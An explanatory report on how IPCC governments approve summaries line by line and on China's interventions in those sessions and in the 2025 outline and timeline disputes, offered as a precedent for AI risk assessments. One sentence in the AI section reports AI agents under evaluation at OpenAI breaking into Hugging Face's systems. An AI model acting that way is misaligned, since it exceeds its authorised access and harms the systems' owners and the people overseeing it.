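# China's record in approving IPCC summaries and what it suggests for joint AI risk assessment

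## The climate and AI assessments being compared

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that reviews published research on climate change and reports the results to governments. Each of its main reports opens with a short summary. Before the summary can be published, government delegates must approve each line by consensus in a session with the scientists who drafted it. Delegates from China, one of the IPCC's 195 member states, have contested confidence levels, statements about causes, the grouping of countries and emission figures in these sessions, often alongside other states.

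Since 2023, governments have also backed international scientific reports on artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks. If they ever insisted on approving such a report line by line, the IPCC sessions would be the closest precedent, and China's conduct in them would offer some evidence of what to expect.

### What the IPCC produces

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It assesses existing literature and does no research of its own. Each assessment cycle typically lasts five to seven years, and three Working Groups divide the subject. Working Group I covers the physical science of how far the climate has changed and why. Working Group II covers impacts, vulnerability and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Each group produces a large volume, and a synthesis report then combines the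 three with any special reports from the same cycle. This outline comes from *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (ENB), an independent reporting service that observes IPCC meetings. Much of what outsiders know about how individual countries act at those meetings comes from the ENB.

The IPCC has completed six assessments, in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, and a seventh is under way. According to the IPCC, governments agreed the outlines of the seventh assessment's three volumes in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) reports that they had still not settled a timeline that November. The most recent full set of Working Group and synthesis summaries therefore dates from 2021 to 2023.

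### Approval and acceptance

Under the IPCC's rules of procedure (2013), governments *approve* the Summary for Policymakers (SPM) of a Working Group report, which means that they discuss and agree it line by line. They only *accept* the chapters, which means they declare that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, but they do not negotiate the wording. An IPCC fact sheet for general readers (2024) describes acceptance in much the same way. The cover of the full report must say it was accepted by the Working Group "but not approved in detail".

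Part of the reason for this split is practical. The chapters are so long and technical that a plenary could not rewrite them in a week, and the rules of procedure admit as much. An SPM is short enough to argue over: for the synthesis report, the rules envisage five to ten pages. (The synthesis report also has a longer text of 30 to 50 pages, which governments *adopt* section by section, roughly a page at a time.)

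The other reason is political. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, draws on her observation of IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022 and explains that approval is supposed to give governments ownership of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that the report belonged to all governments because they had all approved it. A state that has agreed to a sentence should then find it hard to dispute that sentence in the UN climate negotiations. The SPM is also the most widely read and influential text the IPCC writes, according to *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024), with short sentences that are easy to reuse in news reports and ministers' speeches.

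Governments can feel little ownership of a summary they have approved. After the United States approved the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, it had a statement added to the meeting record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. De Pryck takes this as a sign that a government can approve a conclusion without accepting it.

Governments also cannot change the text freely. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, for which the lead authors are responsible, and the authors attend the session to defend that consistency. But changes to the summary can also affect the chapters. Once governments have accepted the chapters, IPCC rules allow authors to make only minor editorial changes and those needed for consistency with the summary, so a sentence that delegates have rewritten can lead to a correction in the underlying report. The authors must list such corrections in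 writing.

### Likelihood terms and confidence levels

A dispute in an approval session can be over a single word, because IPCC authors give some ordinary words a fixed meaning. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales for such words.

A *likelihood term* stands for a range of probability. Authors use it when they can quantify how probable an outcome is, whether from statistics, model runs or a survey of expert views. A *confidence level* expresses how well founded a finding is. Authors choose it by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts and studies as low, medium or high. Stronger evidence or agreement raises the level on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The mapping from ratings to levels is deliberately loose, so two author teams could assign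 different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement.

The numbers behind these words have changed. The 2007 reports followed the guidance in IPCC (2005), and later reports have followed the 2010 version.

| Term | IPCC guidance of 2005 | Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 66–100% |
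| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 0–33% |
| Very high confidence | at least 9 in 10 chance of being correct | no number |
| High confidence | about 8 in 10 | no number |
| Medium confidence | about 5 in 10 | no number |
| Low confidence | about 2 in 10 | no number |
| Very low confidence | less than 1 in 10 | no number |

The likelihood ranges are nested. "Likely" covers 66% to 100% and "very likely" covers 90% to 100%, so whatever is very likely is also likely. If the evidence supports "very likely" and a delegation persuades the authors to write "likely", the sentence is still true but less informative. The reader learns only that the probability is at least 66%, when the evidence supported at least 90%. An author under pressure can accept that more easily than an error.

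The guidance for the 2007 reports also used nested probability ranges, but the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* gives separate bands, with "likely" at 66 to 90% and "very likely" at 90 to 99%. Under the separate bands, changing "very likely" to "likely" would make a different claim, that the probability is no higher than 90%.

In 2010, the IPCC removed the numbers from its confidence levels. The InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, had reviewed the IPCC that year. It advised against using the confidence scale to attach subjective probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes, according to *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, an annex to the IPCC's new guidance. The guidance kept the five confidence terms but said that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". In 2007, a step down from "very high" to "high"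 confidence meant going from at least 90% to about 80%. In later reports, the same step still means lower confidence, but by an unspecified amount.

The 2010 guidance also lets authors omit both scales and state a finding as fact where the evidence is overwhelming. The 2023 synthesis summary uses neither scale in its first sentence, which states that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming".

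*Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, records complaints that authors applied the guidance inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the boundaries between the scales were unclear. A government delegate who queries "high confidence" may want a weaker sentence for political reasons, but may also have found a qualifier that the authors chose badly.

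### The two AI assessments

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where participating governments backed a shared review of the science on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. Independent researchers write the text, and an advisory panel of experts nominated by some 30 governments and several international organisations comments on it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. According to *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, the 2026 report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and the wider effects of mass use on society.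 The report leaves several questions open for lack of evidence, including whether AI has so far helped cyberattackers more than defenders.

The second body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI panel), which the UN General Assembly established by resolution on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions of the world. The UN selected them in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, and they first met on 3 March. They serve for three years, independently of any government, institution or company, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard of Hong Kong. This independence applies to their role on the panel; some have employers with a stake in the subject, and one is an executive at Google DeepMind. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so the two AI assessments are less separate than their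 different origins suggest.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had issued two main texts by early October 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July and covers seven fields, from the technical state of AI to human rights and the economy. The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's next annual report is due to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

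Governments do not approve the text of either AI assessment line by line. The writers of the International AI Safety Report decide its content. The UN AI panel published its preliminary report five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss it, and it released the September brief as an "advance unedited version". The IPCC is therefore a precedent for a proposal, and its record does not describe how AI assessments work today.

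The proposal does have precedents, however. De Pryck notes that other bodies have already copied the IPCC's approval of summaries, including the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity and the UN Environment Programme in its *Global Environment Outlook*. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also draws comparisons with climate and biodiversity in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). He argues that such a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that it loses authority when the two are out of balance. Line-by-line approval is one way to gain political legitimacy, and the IPCC's experience can help to estimate how much it reduces credibility and how much time it takes.

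### What the records of IPCC sessions can show

The SPMs are of little help in finding out which governments wanted what, because the approved text does not show the disagreements behind it. Finding that out requires the ENB reports, which name the countries that spoke in plenary and often summarize what they asked for.

Delegates also settle text outside plenary. When a dispute drags on, the chair can send it to a contact group, a formal side meeting that two delegates chair, or to a huddle, an informal one called on the spot. ENB covers the deliberations in plenary and may report the outcome of a side meeting, but it does not report which country argued for what there.

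At the session on the 2023 synthesis report, for example, the draft summary contained a sentence on how greenhouse gases had contributed to warming, with carbon dioxide and methane named in brackets. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia asked in plenary to delete the bracketed text, while the United States preferred to keep it. New Zealand suggested a wording that would have ranked the two gases. The authors accepted it, but Saudi Arabia and China opposed it. The chair then called a huddle, and its facilitator returned with a compromise that deleted the bracketed text and put the exact contribution of each gas in a new footnote.

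China publicly asked for a deletion, four other states wanted the same, and the deletion happened. This does not establish whether China's or India's arguments persuaded the huddle, or whether the authors simply came up with a neater solution. It is also unclear whether the text became weaker, because the gases are less prominent in a footnote, but the footnote gives more precise figures than the draft did.

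Simple counts of interventions have a similar problem. Earlier in the same session, China supported Luxembourg's request to add a temperature figure for 2001 to 2020, which the authors then proposed to include. A tally that scored every Chinese intervention as an attempt to weaken the science would misclassify this one.

Silence in plenary is also hard to interpret, because a state that says little may have had no objection or may have got the wording it wanted months earlier. Governments send written comments on the drafts before they meet, and De Pryck reports that authors use these to identify likely "red lines", sometimes censoring themselves as a result. The IPCC publishes the drafts, review comments and authors' replies once a report is final, so some of this earlier influence can be traced. There is no comparable public record of the side meetings. The evidence is therefore a much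 better guide to how often China intervened publicly than to how much influence it had. An ENB entry showing that China objected to a sentence and that the sentence changed is not enough to establish that China caused the change.

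## How governments approve a summary line by line

Before the approval session for an IPCC summary, governments comment in writing on a draft of about 30 pages. The authors revise it in response, and Hughes reports that governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Delegates and authors then usually have about five days to agree on every sentence and figure.

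### The path of one sentence

Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a podium where the chair sits with the people who wrote the section under discussion. A screen shows the draft sentence. One of the authors explains what has changed in it since the last version and which part of the underlying report supports it, and the chair asks for comments. Delegates query a term, object to it or propose another, and the authors judge whether the report supports each proposal. Once the objections stop, the chair brings down a gavel, the sentence turns green, and the next one comes up.

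De Pryck has drawn a flowchart of how a sentence moves through approval. It passes at once if no delegation asks to speak. If some do, it passes once the authors' replies or rewording satisfy them. Otherwise the chair moves the dispute out of plenary. A huddle may be enough if only a few delegations are unhappy, but if many are, the chair sets up a contact group with co-chairs from a developed and a developing country. Any compromise goes back to the plenary, where delegations can still reject it. If the disagreement persists, governments can delete the sentence, or keep it and record the dissent, which is more realistic when only a few object.

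*A philosopher at the IPCC* (Broome 2014) describes a long negotiation over one page. Broome, an Oxford moral philosopher and a lead author of the 2014 mitigation report, had helped write a page on ethics for its summary, which governments considered in Berlin that April. The plenary could not agree on the page, so its authors went to a contact group with delegates from dozens of countries. They worked from eight in the morning until midnight for three and a half days, and the text grew to three pages. Delegates commented, the authors left to rewrite, and delegates commented again. Some delegates sent their governments photographs of the screen and took instructions by phone.

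On Wednesday evening, the delegates formed a huddle and tried to write the text themselves while the authors looked on. They mainly disagreed over whether to mention a right to development, as developing countries wanted. They came back with two versions and told the authors that developed countries would reject one and developing countries the other. Private negotiations on Thursday produced a text that the contact group could accept, and at 1.20 on Friday morning the plenary passed it within minutes.

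### Consensus and the footnote

IPCC governments seek consensus on the text and do not vote on it. Principles dating from 1991 require them to use their best endeavours to reach consensus and, where they fail, to explain the differing views and record them on request. Delegates can join a consensus without being enthusiastic about the text. De Pryck describes disputes as ending in silence, when delegates stop asking for the floor and the sentence stands as the group's position.

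A single delegation can therefore hold up a sentence by objecting to it, but it cannot insert one over the objections of others. If the dispute is not resolved, the sentence is usually dropped. This favours delegations that want a subject left out, because they can get their way by refusing every compromise, while those that want to keep the sentence have to persuade everyone else.

The IPCC has some protection against this because it can publish a disputed sentence with a footnote naming the governments that disagree. Few delegates want their country named in such a footnote, and De Pryck finds that they generally ask to put their reservations in the minutes instead. This is probably because journalists and ministers read the summary, while hardly anyone reads the minutes.

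According to Hughes, Saudi Arabia's delegation to a 1995 session in Madrid missed the side meeting where other delegates and the authors worked out a text, and then objected to the text in plenary. It withdrew the objection when faced with being the only country in the footnote.

The threat of being named in a footnote probably works less well against a group of countries. They would share the embarrassment, and a long list of names would suggest a real division among governments rather than one obstinate delegation. China has often objected together with other states, which makes its objections harder to isolate. Governments that oppose a deletion can also ask for a footnote. In Berlin, the Netherlands proposed one to record its objection to the removal of some references, but Broome writes that the proposal failed.

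### Means of pressure

The authors' main power is the author check, their right to reject wording that the underlying report does not support. De Pryck thinks governments could not override it without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors also prepare to defend their text. Before the 2013 session on the physical science summary, one chapter's authors had learned from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked its focus on cumulative emissions, the running total of carbon dioxide that people have released. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea of a carbon budget developed, reports that they made sure they could back up each sentence of the chapter. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil did oppose the reference to cumulative emissions, which was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved.

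The author check has weaknesses. The IPCC strongly encourages authors to accept compromises, including some they would rather refuse, and not all delegates respect the authors' authority. In the 1995 dispute, the head of the Saudi delegation told Ben Santer, a lead author, that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion".

Authors can also threaten to leave. In Berlin, a delegate privately warned Broome and his colleagues that his delegation was close to deleting the whole ethics section. They replied that they would then no longer be authors of the summary and could publish what they liked in the press. They added that the deletion would embarrass those responsible, because the IPCC had made a show of including ethics. This seemed to calm the delegates.

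De Pryck cites a later essay by Broome for a very similar story, in which a paragraph on climate justice was nearly deleted, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative". She places it at the session on the 2014 synthesis report, some months after Berlin. The two accounts may describe the same event, since they are so alike and both have agreement following the next day.

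Such a threat needs authors who act together. On the last night in Berlin, governments were deleting other material, and Broome thought a joint threat by the authors to withdraw their names might have stopped them. But it was 4.30 in the morning, the authors were scattered around the room, and some were not fully awake.

Chairs manage the session mainly through timing. Hughes, who interviewed participants, found that experienced chairs go slowly at first to earn the delegates' trust, then rely on that trust later when everyone wants to finish. Chairs also decide whether contentious text comes early or late and who presides over it. Releasing the final draft early gives governments time to prepare stronger objections, but if it arrives late they may spend the first hours complaining. Leaving difficult text until the end can backfire, as it did at one session in 2007, which ended with an all-night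 meeting that ran into an extra day.

Delegates can also delay the approval. They can speak on every paragraph, reopen text that the plenary has already approved, or stay away from a side meeting and then reject its outcome because they were not there. A small delegation may have a genuine reason for missing a side meeting, since it cannot attend several groups at once. Some of the delay looks more like indifference to the time than a tactic. Near midnight on the fourth of the five days in Berlin, with three-quarters of the text still open, one delegation took several minutes to change "peaking in the first half of the century" to "peaking before 2050". Hughes notes that delegations have to use delay sparingly, because it causes lasting resentment that can reduce their influence.

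A large delegation has an advantage in this process. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of five synthesis report sessions, Hughes counts 104 that sent a single delegate. By the 2007 reports, China was sending one of the largest delegations, averaging about 15 people. Yet in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on the three Working Group sessions of 2021 and 2022, China made 3% of the recorded interventions, the eighth-highest share, compared with 15% for India, 11% for Saudi Arabia and 9% for the United States. These figures cover only the plenary and leave out the side meetings, where a large team helps most.

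The IPCC's *Ad Hoc Group on Lessons Learned from the Sixth Assessment Cycle* (2024) listed ideas for changing how the IPCC manages time, including parallel contact groups, more support for small delegations and "hard stops" for meetings, but endorsed none of them. More parallel groups would save time but stretch small delegations further. Hard stops would prevent all-night sessions, but they might also help a delegation that wants a sentence deleted, since it would only need to keep objecting until the scheduled end.

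### What the author check does not stop

Suppose the authors judge a claim to be 92% probable and call it "very likely", but a delegation asks for "likely" instead. The range for "likely" includes the whole range for "very likely", so the authors cannot reject the weaker term as false.

| Wording | Range | True if the probability is 92%? | Lowest probability in the range | Same figure as odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
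| Virtually certain | 99–100% | No | 99% | 99 to 1 |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Yes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Likely | 66–100% | Yes | 66% | about 2 to 1 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | No | 33% | about 1 to 2 |

The new wording gives the reader much less information, because the guaranteed minimum probability falls from 90% to 66%. As far as the reader can tell, the chance that the claim is wrong could now be as high as 34%, compared with at most 10% under the previous wording. The authors still estimate that chance at 8%.

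The author check therefore prevents overstatement better than understatement. A request for "virtually certain" fails because 92% is below 99%, but a request for "likely" passes because any claim that the authors consider very likely is also likely. The check does limit how far a delegation can weaken the wording, since the authors could reject "about as likely as not" as false. They can also argue that the summary should say "very likely" because the chapter does. This is a good argument, but it is about which of two true sentences is better, and they may have to make it at three in the morning to a delegation that is willing to wait.

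Confidence levels do not overlap in this way, so authors can more easily say that a lower level is wrong. But the guidance is loose enough that a delegation has some room to argue for the level below.

Some vague wording is already in the draft summary before governments see it. In *Philosophy protects the climate*, Broome (2025) recalls that he and the economists wanted short, exact sentences, while other authors preferred long ones full of caveats. He later saw that the vague sentences made consensus easier by giving governments less to disagree with. Comparing the draft with the approved text would miss this kind of weakening.

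Sometimes no wording is acceptable to everyone. As a second illustration, again invented, imagine a chapter that finds a 20% rise in emissions, most of it in middle-income countries. Delegation A wants the summary to show where the rise occurred. Delegation B does not want it to single out middle-income countries. The chapter supports all three of these versions:

| Wording | Delegation A | Delegation B |
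|---|---|---|
| Emissions rose by 20%, mostly in middle-income countries | Accepts | Rejects, because it singles out the group |
| Emissions rose by 20% | Rejects, because it hides where the rise occurred | Accepts |
| Emissions rose by 20%, mostly in middle-income countries, whose past emissions were low | Rejects, because it sounds like an excuse | Rejects, because it still singles out the group |

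Checking with the authors cannot settle the disagreement, because every proposed version is true. If neither delegation gives way, the summary loses the whole sentence, including the 20% figure. Which delegation gives way depends on how much each minds losing the sentence. If B would be content with no sentence, but A would prefer the bare figure to nothing, A will probably accept the bare figure as the deadline approaches. In Berlin, governments did delete figures on emissions by income group, though these remained in the chapters and in the Technical Summary, a longer text that governments do not edit.

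### How much the drafts change

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final texts for all eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments. Each summary grew by 17% to 53%. The average length, excluding figures and tables, rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth.

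Some of this growth came before the approval sessions. The researchers measured it from the draft that governments received for written comment, which the authors revise before they meet the delegates. For the 2014 summary on impacts, the researchers also had the revised draft, which was 13% longer than the one sent for comment. The final text was 25% longer than the one sent for comment.

Mach and colleagues assigned up to two purposes, such as clarity or policy relevance, to each of the 886 changes to this one summary. The summary's writers had made 598 of the changes before the session. The other 288, made during it, were about a third of the changes but added 46% of the extra length. Changes made during the session were less often about clarity and scientific rigour than earlier ones, and more often about policy relevance (15% of purposes, against 6%) and adding examples and concepts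 (15% against 8%).

"Degree of qualification", the category that seems closest to disputes over likelihood and confidence, made up only 34 of the 576 purposes (6%) during the session. This suggests that most of what delegates and authors do in an approval session does not involve disputes over certainty. The count does not show how much those disputes matter, however, because removing "very" from a central finding counts the same as correcting a typographical error.

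The researchers chose this summary because they knew it best, and they used that knowledge to explain why the authors had made each change. Three of the four, Mach, Mastrandrea and Field, had helped write the IPCC's 2010 guidance on uncertainty, and Field had served on the IPCC's Bureau, which helps run the organisation. The purpose assigned to each change depends on the researchers' judgement, although the word counts do not. A change they classed as adding "balance" may have begun with a delegate protecting a negotiating position.

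Politically sensitive passages usually got longer. The findings on cumulative emissions that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had resisted in 2013 grew from 145 words to 275, and a passage on an apparent pause in warming grew from 54 to 128. Extra words can be explanations or caveats, so a longer passage does not by itself show that a finding became weaker.

Governments deleted text mainly where they could not reach consensus. Mach and colleagues calculated the ratio of words deleted to words added for each summary. It was 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, 0.33 for the 2014 summary on mitigation, and no more than 0.17 for the other six. Participants described both sessions as unusually tense, the 2007 one partly because of disputes over confidence levels. The tension may have caused the deletions, but the researchers also consider whether authors caused the tension by rewriting the drafts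 so heavily before the session that delegates struggled to review them in time.

The 2022 mitigation summary grew even more, from 31 pages to 53, making it the longest so far. Hughes suggests that some governments may have wanted to slow the spread of its findings by making it longer, since short messages are easier to spread. The page count isn't enough to show this, because governments also ask for additions they find useful. Many of the additions to the 2014 summary on impacts were explanations and examples.

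### Whether the changes are political

Much of the evidence contradicts the 2007 claim by John Houghton, a former co-chair of Working Group I, that "no changes were made" to the summaries "for political or ideological reasons". De Pryck quotes this claim as typical of how the IPCC's leaders long presented the process. By then, observers had documented attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States in the IPCC's early years to delay action by stressing the remaining uncertainties. After the Berlin session, an author who had written a section on international cooperation said that government representatives in closed contact groups had "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". Broome called the deletion of the income-group figures censorship for purely political reasons.

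Authors may overstate how political the process is when governments have just cut their text. De Pryck, who watched the sessions as a researcher, thinks governments' comments are sometimes politically motivated when their interests are at stake, but that most comments make the summary clearer.

A narrower version of Houghton's claim holds up. Broome was furious with the process, yet he accepts that the authors approved everything in the Berlin summary. Their check seems to have kept out statements they considered false. But it applies to what a sentence says, so it doesn't stop a delegation from proposing accurate wording for purely political reasons. It also doesn't cover sentences that governments delete, because no wording is left to check.

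## China's influence outside the approval session

By the time governments meet to approve a summary, they have already elected the scientists who oversee the report, agreed on its outline, nominated authors and commented on drafts. They also decide when the report is due, and in the current assessment they have argued over that date for nearly three years. China's part in this earlier work has grown since the IPCC's first years.

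### The growth of the Chinese delegation

Hughes found few references to Chinese interventions in written accounts of the first two assessments. Other governments were more prominent. In 1990 the United States wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet Union wanted the summary to mention possible benefits to farming, and Brazil brought a new study that disputed the draft's figures on tropical deforestation.

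By the 2007 reports, China had become one of the core participants, with delegations averaging about 15 people. It was the only developing country among the ten governments that commented most on the first draft of the 2007 physical science summary. In written comments on the 2014 mitigation summary, it objected to how the draft presented past emissions.

Hughes gives several possible reasons why a country becomes more involved. Governments may learn over time that IPCC text affects climate negotiations, individual delegates may gain confidence, and having a national on the IPCC's Bureau may raise interest at home. The last reason fits the timing of China's growing involvement, since a Chinese scientist first co-chaired Working Group I for the 2001 report. But China's emissions and its stake in the negotiations were also growing over the same years.

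Hughes attributes 24% of recorded interventions in the Working Group sessions of 2021 and 2022 to the European Union and its members, and 3% to China. Three Caribbean states together had 165 mentions, or 6%. That implies about 2,750 mentions in total, so China would have had roughly 80 over three two-week sessions.

These numbers are weak evidence of who changed the text. The Caribbean states had twice China's share, but they often spoke to support the authors. Hughes points out that a government that agrees with Saudi Arabia can stay quiet and let the Saudi delegation object. A delegate's standing also matters, because one suggestion from a respected delegate may change the text more than ten from a newcomer. David Warrilow, for example, led the British delegation until 2016. Others sought his opinion on all IPCC business, and chairs often asked him to run contact groups.

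### Co-chairs, authors and the Meteorological Administration

China's official contact with the IPCC is the China Meteorological Administration, the national weather service. The administration and its research institutes have also supplied co-chairs for Working Group I. Each Working Group has two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and a Chinese scientist has held the developing-country post in Working Group I since the third assessment. Ding Yihui co-chaired the 2001 report. Qin Dahe co-chaired the 2007 and 2013 reports, and was head of the Meteorological Administration for most of the time he worked on the first of them. Zhai Panmao co-chaired the 2021 report, and Zhang Xiaoye co-chairs the report now in preparation.

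A co-chair has a different job from a delegate, even one from the same country. The co-chairs are responsible for the whole Working Group report and have overall charge of preparing its summary. They brief the authors and preside over the approval session, and after months of work they usually want the text approved with as little damage as possible. A delegate represents a national position and sometimes phones a minister for instructions. By convention, the developing-country co-chair opens an approval session and the developed-country co-chair then does most of the chairing, so the Chinese co-chairs have probably had less control over the sessions than their title suggests.

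In Hangzhou in February 2025, governments went through the outlines of the next three Working Group reports. India objected to linking "critical thresholds" in the climate system to levels of global warming. Zhang defended the link as relevant to policy, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). He and his French co-chair, Robert Vautard, also defended the term "tipping points" in a chapter title against objections from India and Saudi Arabia. After a huddle, the term stayed in a longer title, with a footnote defining it. Zhang was acting as a co-chair, so his remarks should not be counted as China's.

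Hughes suggests that supplying scientists can restrain a government, because it cannot easily stray far from science that its own nationals wrote. The effect should be strongest for a country that provides both a co-chair and the Working Group's technical support unit, the office that assists the authors. China has had the co-chair, but France hosts the unit for the current Working Group I. China also seems to have supplied a modest number of authors. Chen Zhenlin, head of the Meteorological Administration, told the Hangzhou session that over 100 Chinese authors had contributed to IPCC reports so far, while the seventh assessment alone has 664 authors.

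The record gives this idea little support. In 2007, with Qin as co-chair, the Chinese delegation joined Saudi Arabia in asking to soften the physical science summary's central finding on human causation. India supplied a co-chair for the 2022 mitigation report but intervened more than any other country in that round of sessions. The United States provided 14% of the authors who drafted the last two sets of summaries, more than any other country, but still distanced itself from the 2018 summary on 1.5°C.

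Some evidence does suggest that having a co-chair restrains China's delegation. In Hangzhou, China welcomed the Working Group I outline and congratulated those who had written it. When India, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Russia opposed plain-language overviews of the chapters, China sided with the co-chairs and most European states. It was much more critical of the other two outlines, where it had no co-chair. But those outlines dealt with national policies, emissions and compensation for damage, which affect Chinese interests more directly than physical science does, and this may fully explain the difference. The post clearly restrains the person who holds it, but it probably does little to restrain the delegation.

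### What China asked for in the outlines

An outline is a list of chapter titles, each with bullet points on what the chapter should cover. Experts had drafted the three outlines at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, and governments then spent most of a week revising them. Several delegations pleaded with the others to avoid a line-by-line negotiation. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said afterwards that the process "had some of the quality of an approval session" (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*).

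However, it lacked the author check. When governments agree an outline, nobody has written the chapters, and the IPCC has not yet chosen most of the people who will. The co-chairs can appeal to the published literature or to the experts who drafted the outline, but they cannot show that removing a topic would make anything false.

However, the bullet points are only indicative. Winston Chow, a co-chair of Working Group II, told delegates that the outline guides authors without influencing their findings. Authors can still write about a subject that governments struck from the outline, but they will probably find it harder to give it much space, and a delegation could later ask why it is in the summary.

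China's recorded requests had mixed results:

| Draft outline | What China wanted | Other states with similar requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter on policies at "national, international, and subnational levels" | Remove "national and subnational" | Russia, Saudi Arabia, India | Title became "Policies and governance and international cooperation" |
| Countries' climate pledges and long-term targets, in the chapter on future emissions | Remove | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Nigeria | Removed, but "current policies" stayed |
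| Emissions from existing and planned long-lived infrastructure | Delete the whole point | Saudi Arabia, India, Kenya and Algeria wanted only "planned" infrastructure out | Whole point deleted |
| Cost of inaction, in the chapters on sectors such as energy and transport | Remove | Saudi Arabia | Became "costs and benefits of mitigation options" |
| "Transboundary" water management | Avoid the term as too sensitive | India, Saudi Arabia | Became "across scales" |
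| Chapter on integration across sectors | Delete | Saudi Arabia | Kept |
| Separate chapter on losses and damages from climate change | Merge into other chapters | None recorded | Kept |

Other states usually shared China's position, as in the approval sessions, and China got more of what it wanted when several large states wanted the same thing. On losses and damages, small island states opposed it, and they cared more about the subject than China did.

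China also justified many of its requests by arguing that science is value-neutral, and that evaluating an individual country's policies is not science because it depends on value judgements. New Zealand replied that assessing policies is a normal part of science and does not amount to prescribing them. France pointed out that the previous mitigation report had included a chapter on national and subnational policies.

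China's argument holds for whether a country's policy is fair, which depends on values, but not for whether the policy reduced emissions, which is an empirical question that researchers regularly publish on. China was also inconsistent, because in the same week it asked for a reference to countries' "historical responsibility" for emissions, which is at least as value-laden as a policy evaluation. Ireland said the reference went far beyond the IPCC's mandate. Developed countries could be selective too. Germany wanted "equitable" removed as normative language but argued for keeping a mention of the cost of inaction.

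Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, objected in a LinkedIn post that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement", "fossil fuels" and the official name for countries' climate pledges, according to *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. She did not blame China alone, and the session record would not justify doing so, because Saudi Arabia and India asked for far more changes than China did.

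### The 2028 deadline

The longest dispute in Hangzhou was over the timetable for the three Working Group reports. Under the Paris Agreement, governments carry out a *global stocktake* every five years to judge their collective progress. The first ended at the 2023 climate summit, which called on countries to move away from fossil fuels. The second is due at COP33, the November 2028 summit. If all three reports come out before then, negotiators can use them.

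Governments had already failed twice to agree on a schedule. In Istanbul in January 2024, they settled only that the Working Group reports would appear in 2028 or 2029, and the synthesis report by late 2029. India and other developing countries complained that developed countries, led by the United States, were trying to shorten the schedule, according to the Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*. In Sofia that summer, a dozen developing countries opposed the faster timetable. They were led by Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China and were concerned that a shorter process would be less inclusive, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*.

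The plan considered at the Hangzhou session was to finish by August 2028. The EU, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada, Chile and Türkiye backed it, and so did Nepal, Malawi and Chad. Jamaica spoke for small island states whose delegates had already left. India, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and South Africa wanted a slower schedule, saying that scientists in developing countries needed more time to publish and governments more time to review drafts. Kenya asked for flexibility. The United States was absent for the first time in the IPCC's history.

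China's position is harder to establish. In the plenary debate on the timetable, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records China asking only how the IPCC would align its work with later stocktakes, given that these come every five years. This may have been a real planning question, since an assessment cycle can take up to seven years, or a polite way of saying that the IPCC should not tie itself to the stocktake at all. Press accounts are more definite. Keating and colleagues say that the Chinese hosts pushed for a longer deadline. Climate Home spoke to three delegates and reported, in an article republished by the Pacific news service PINA, that China, Saudi Arabia and India "strongly pushed back" against the 2028 plan.

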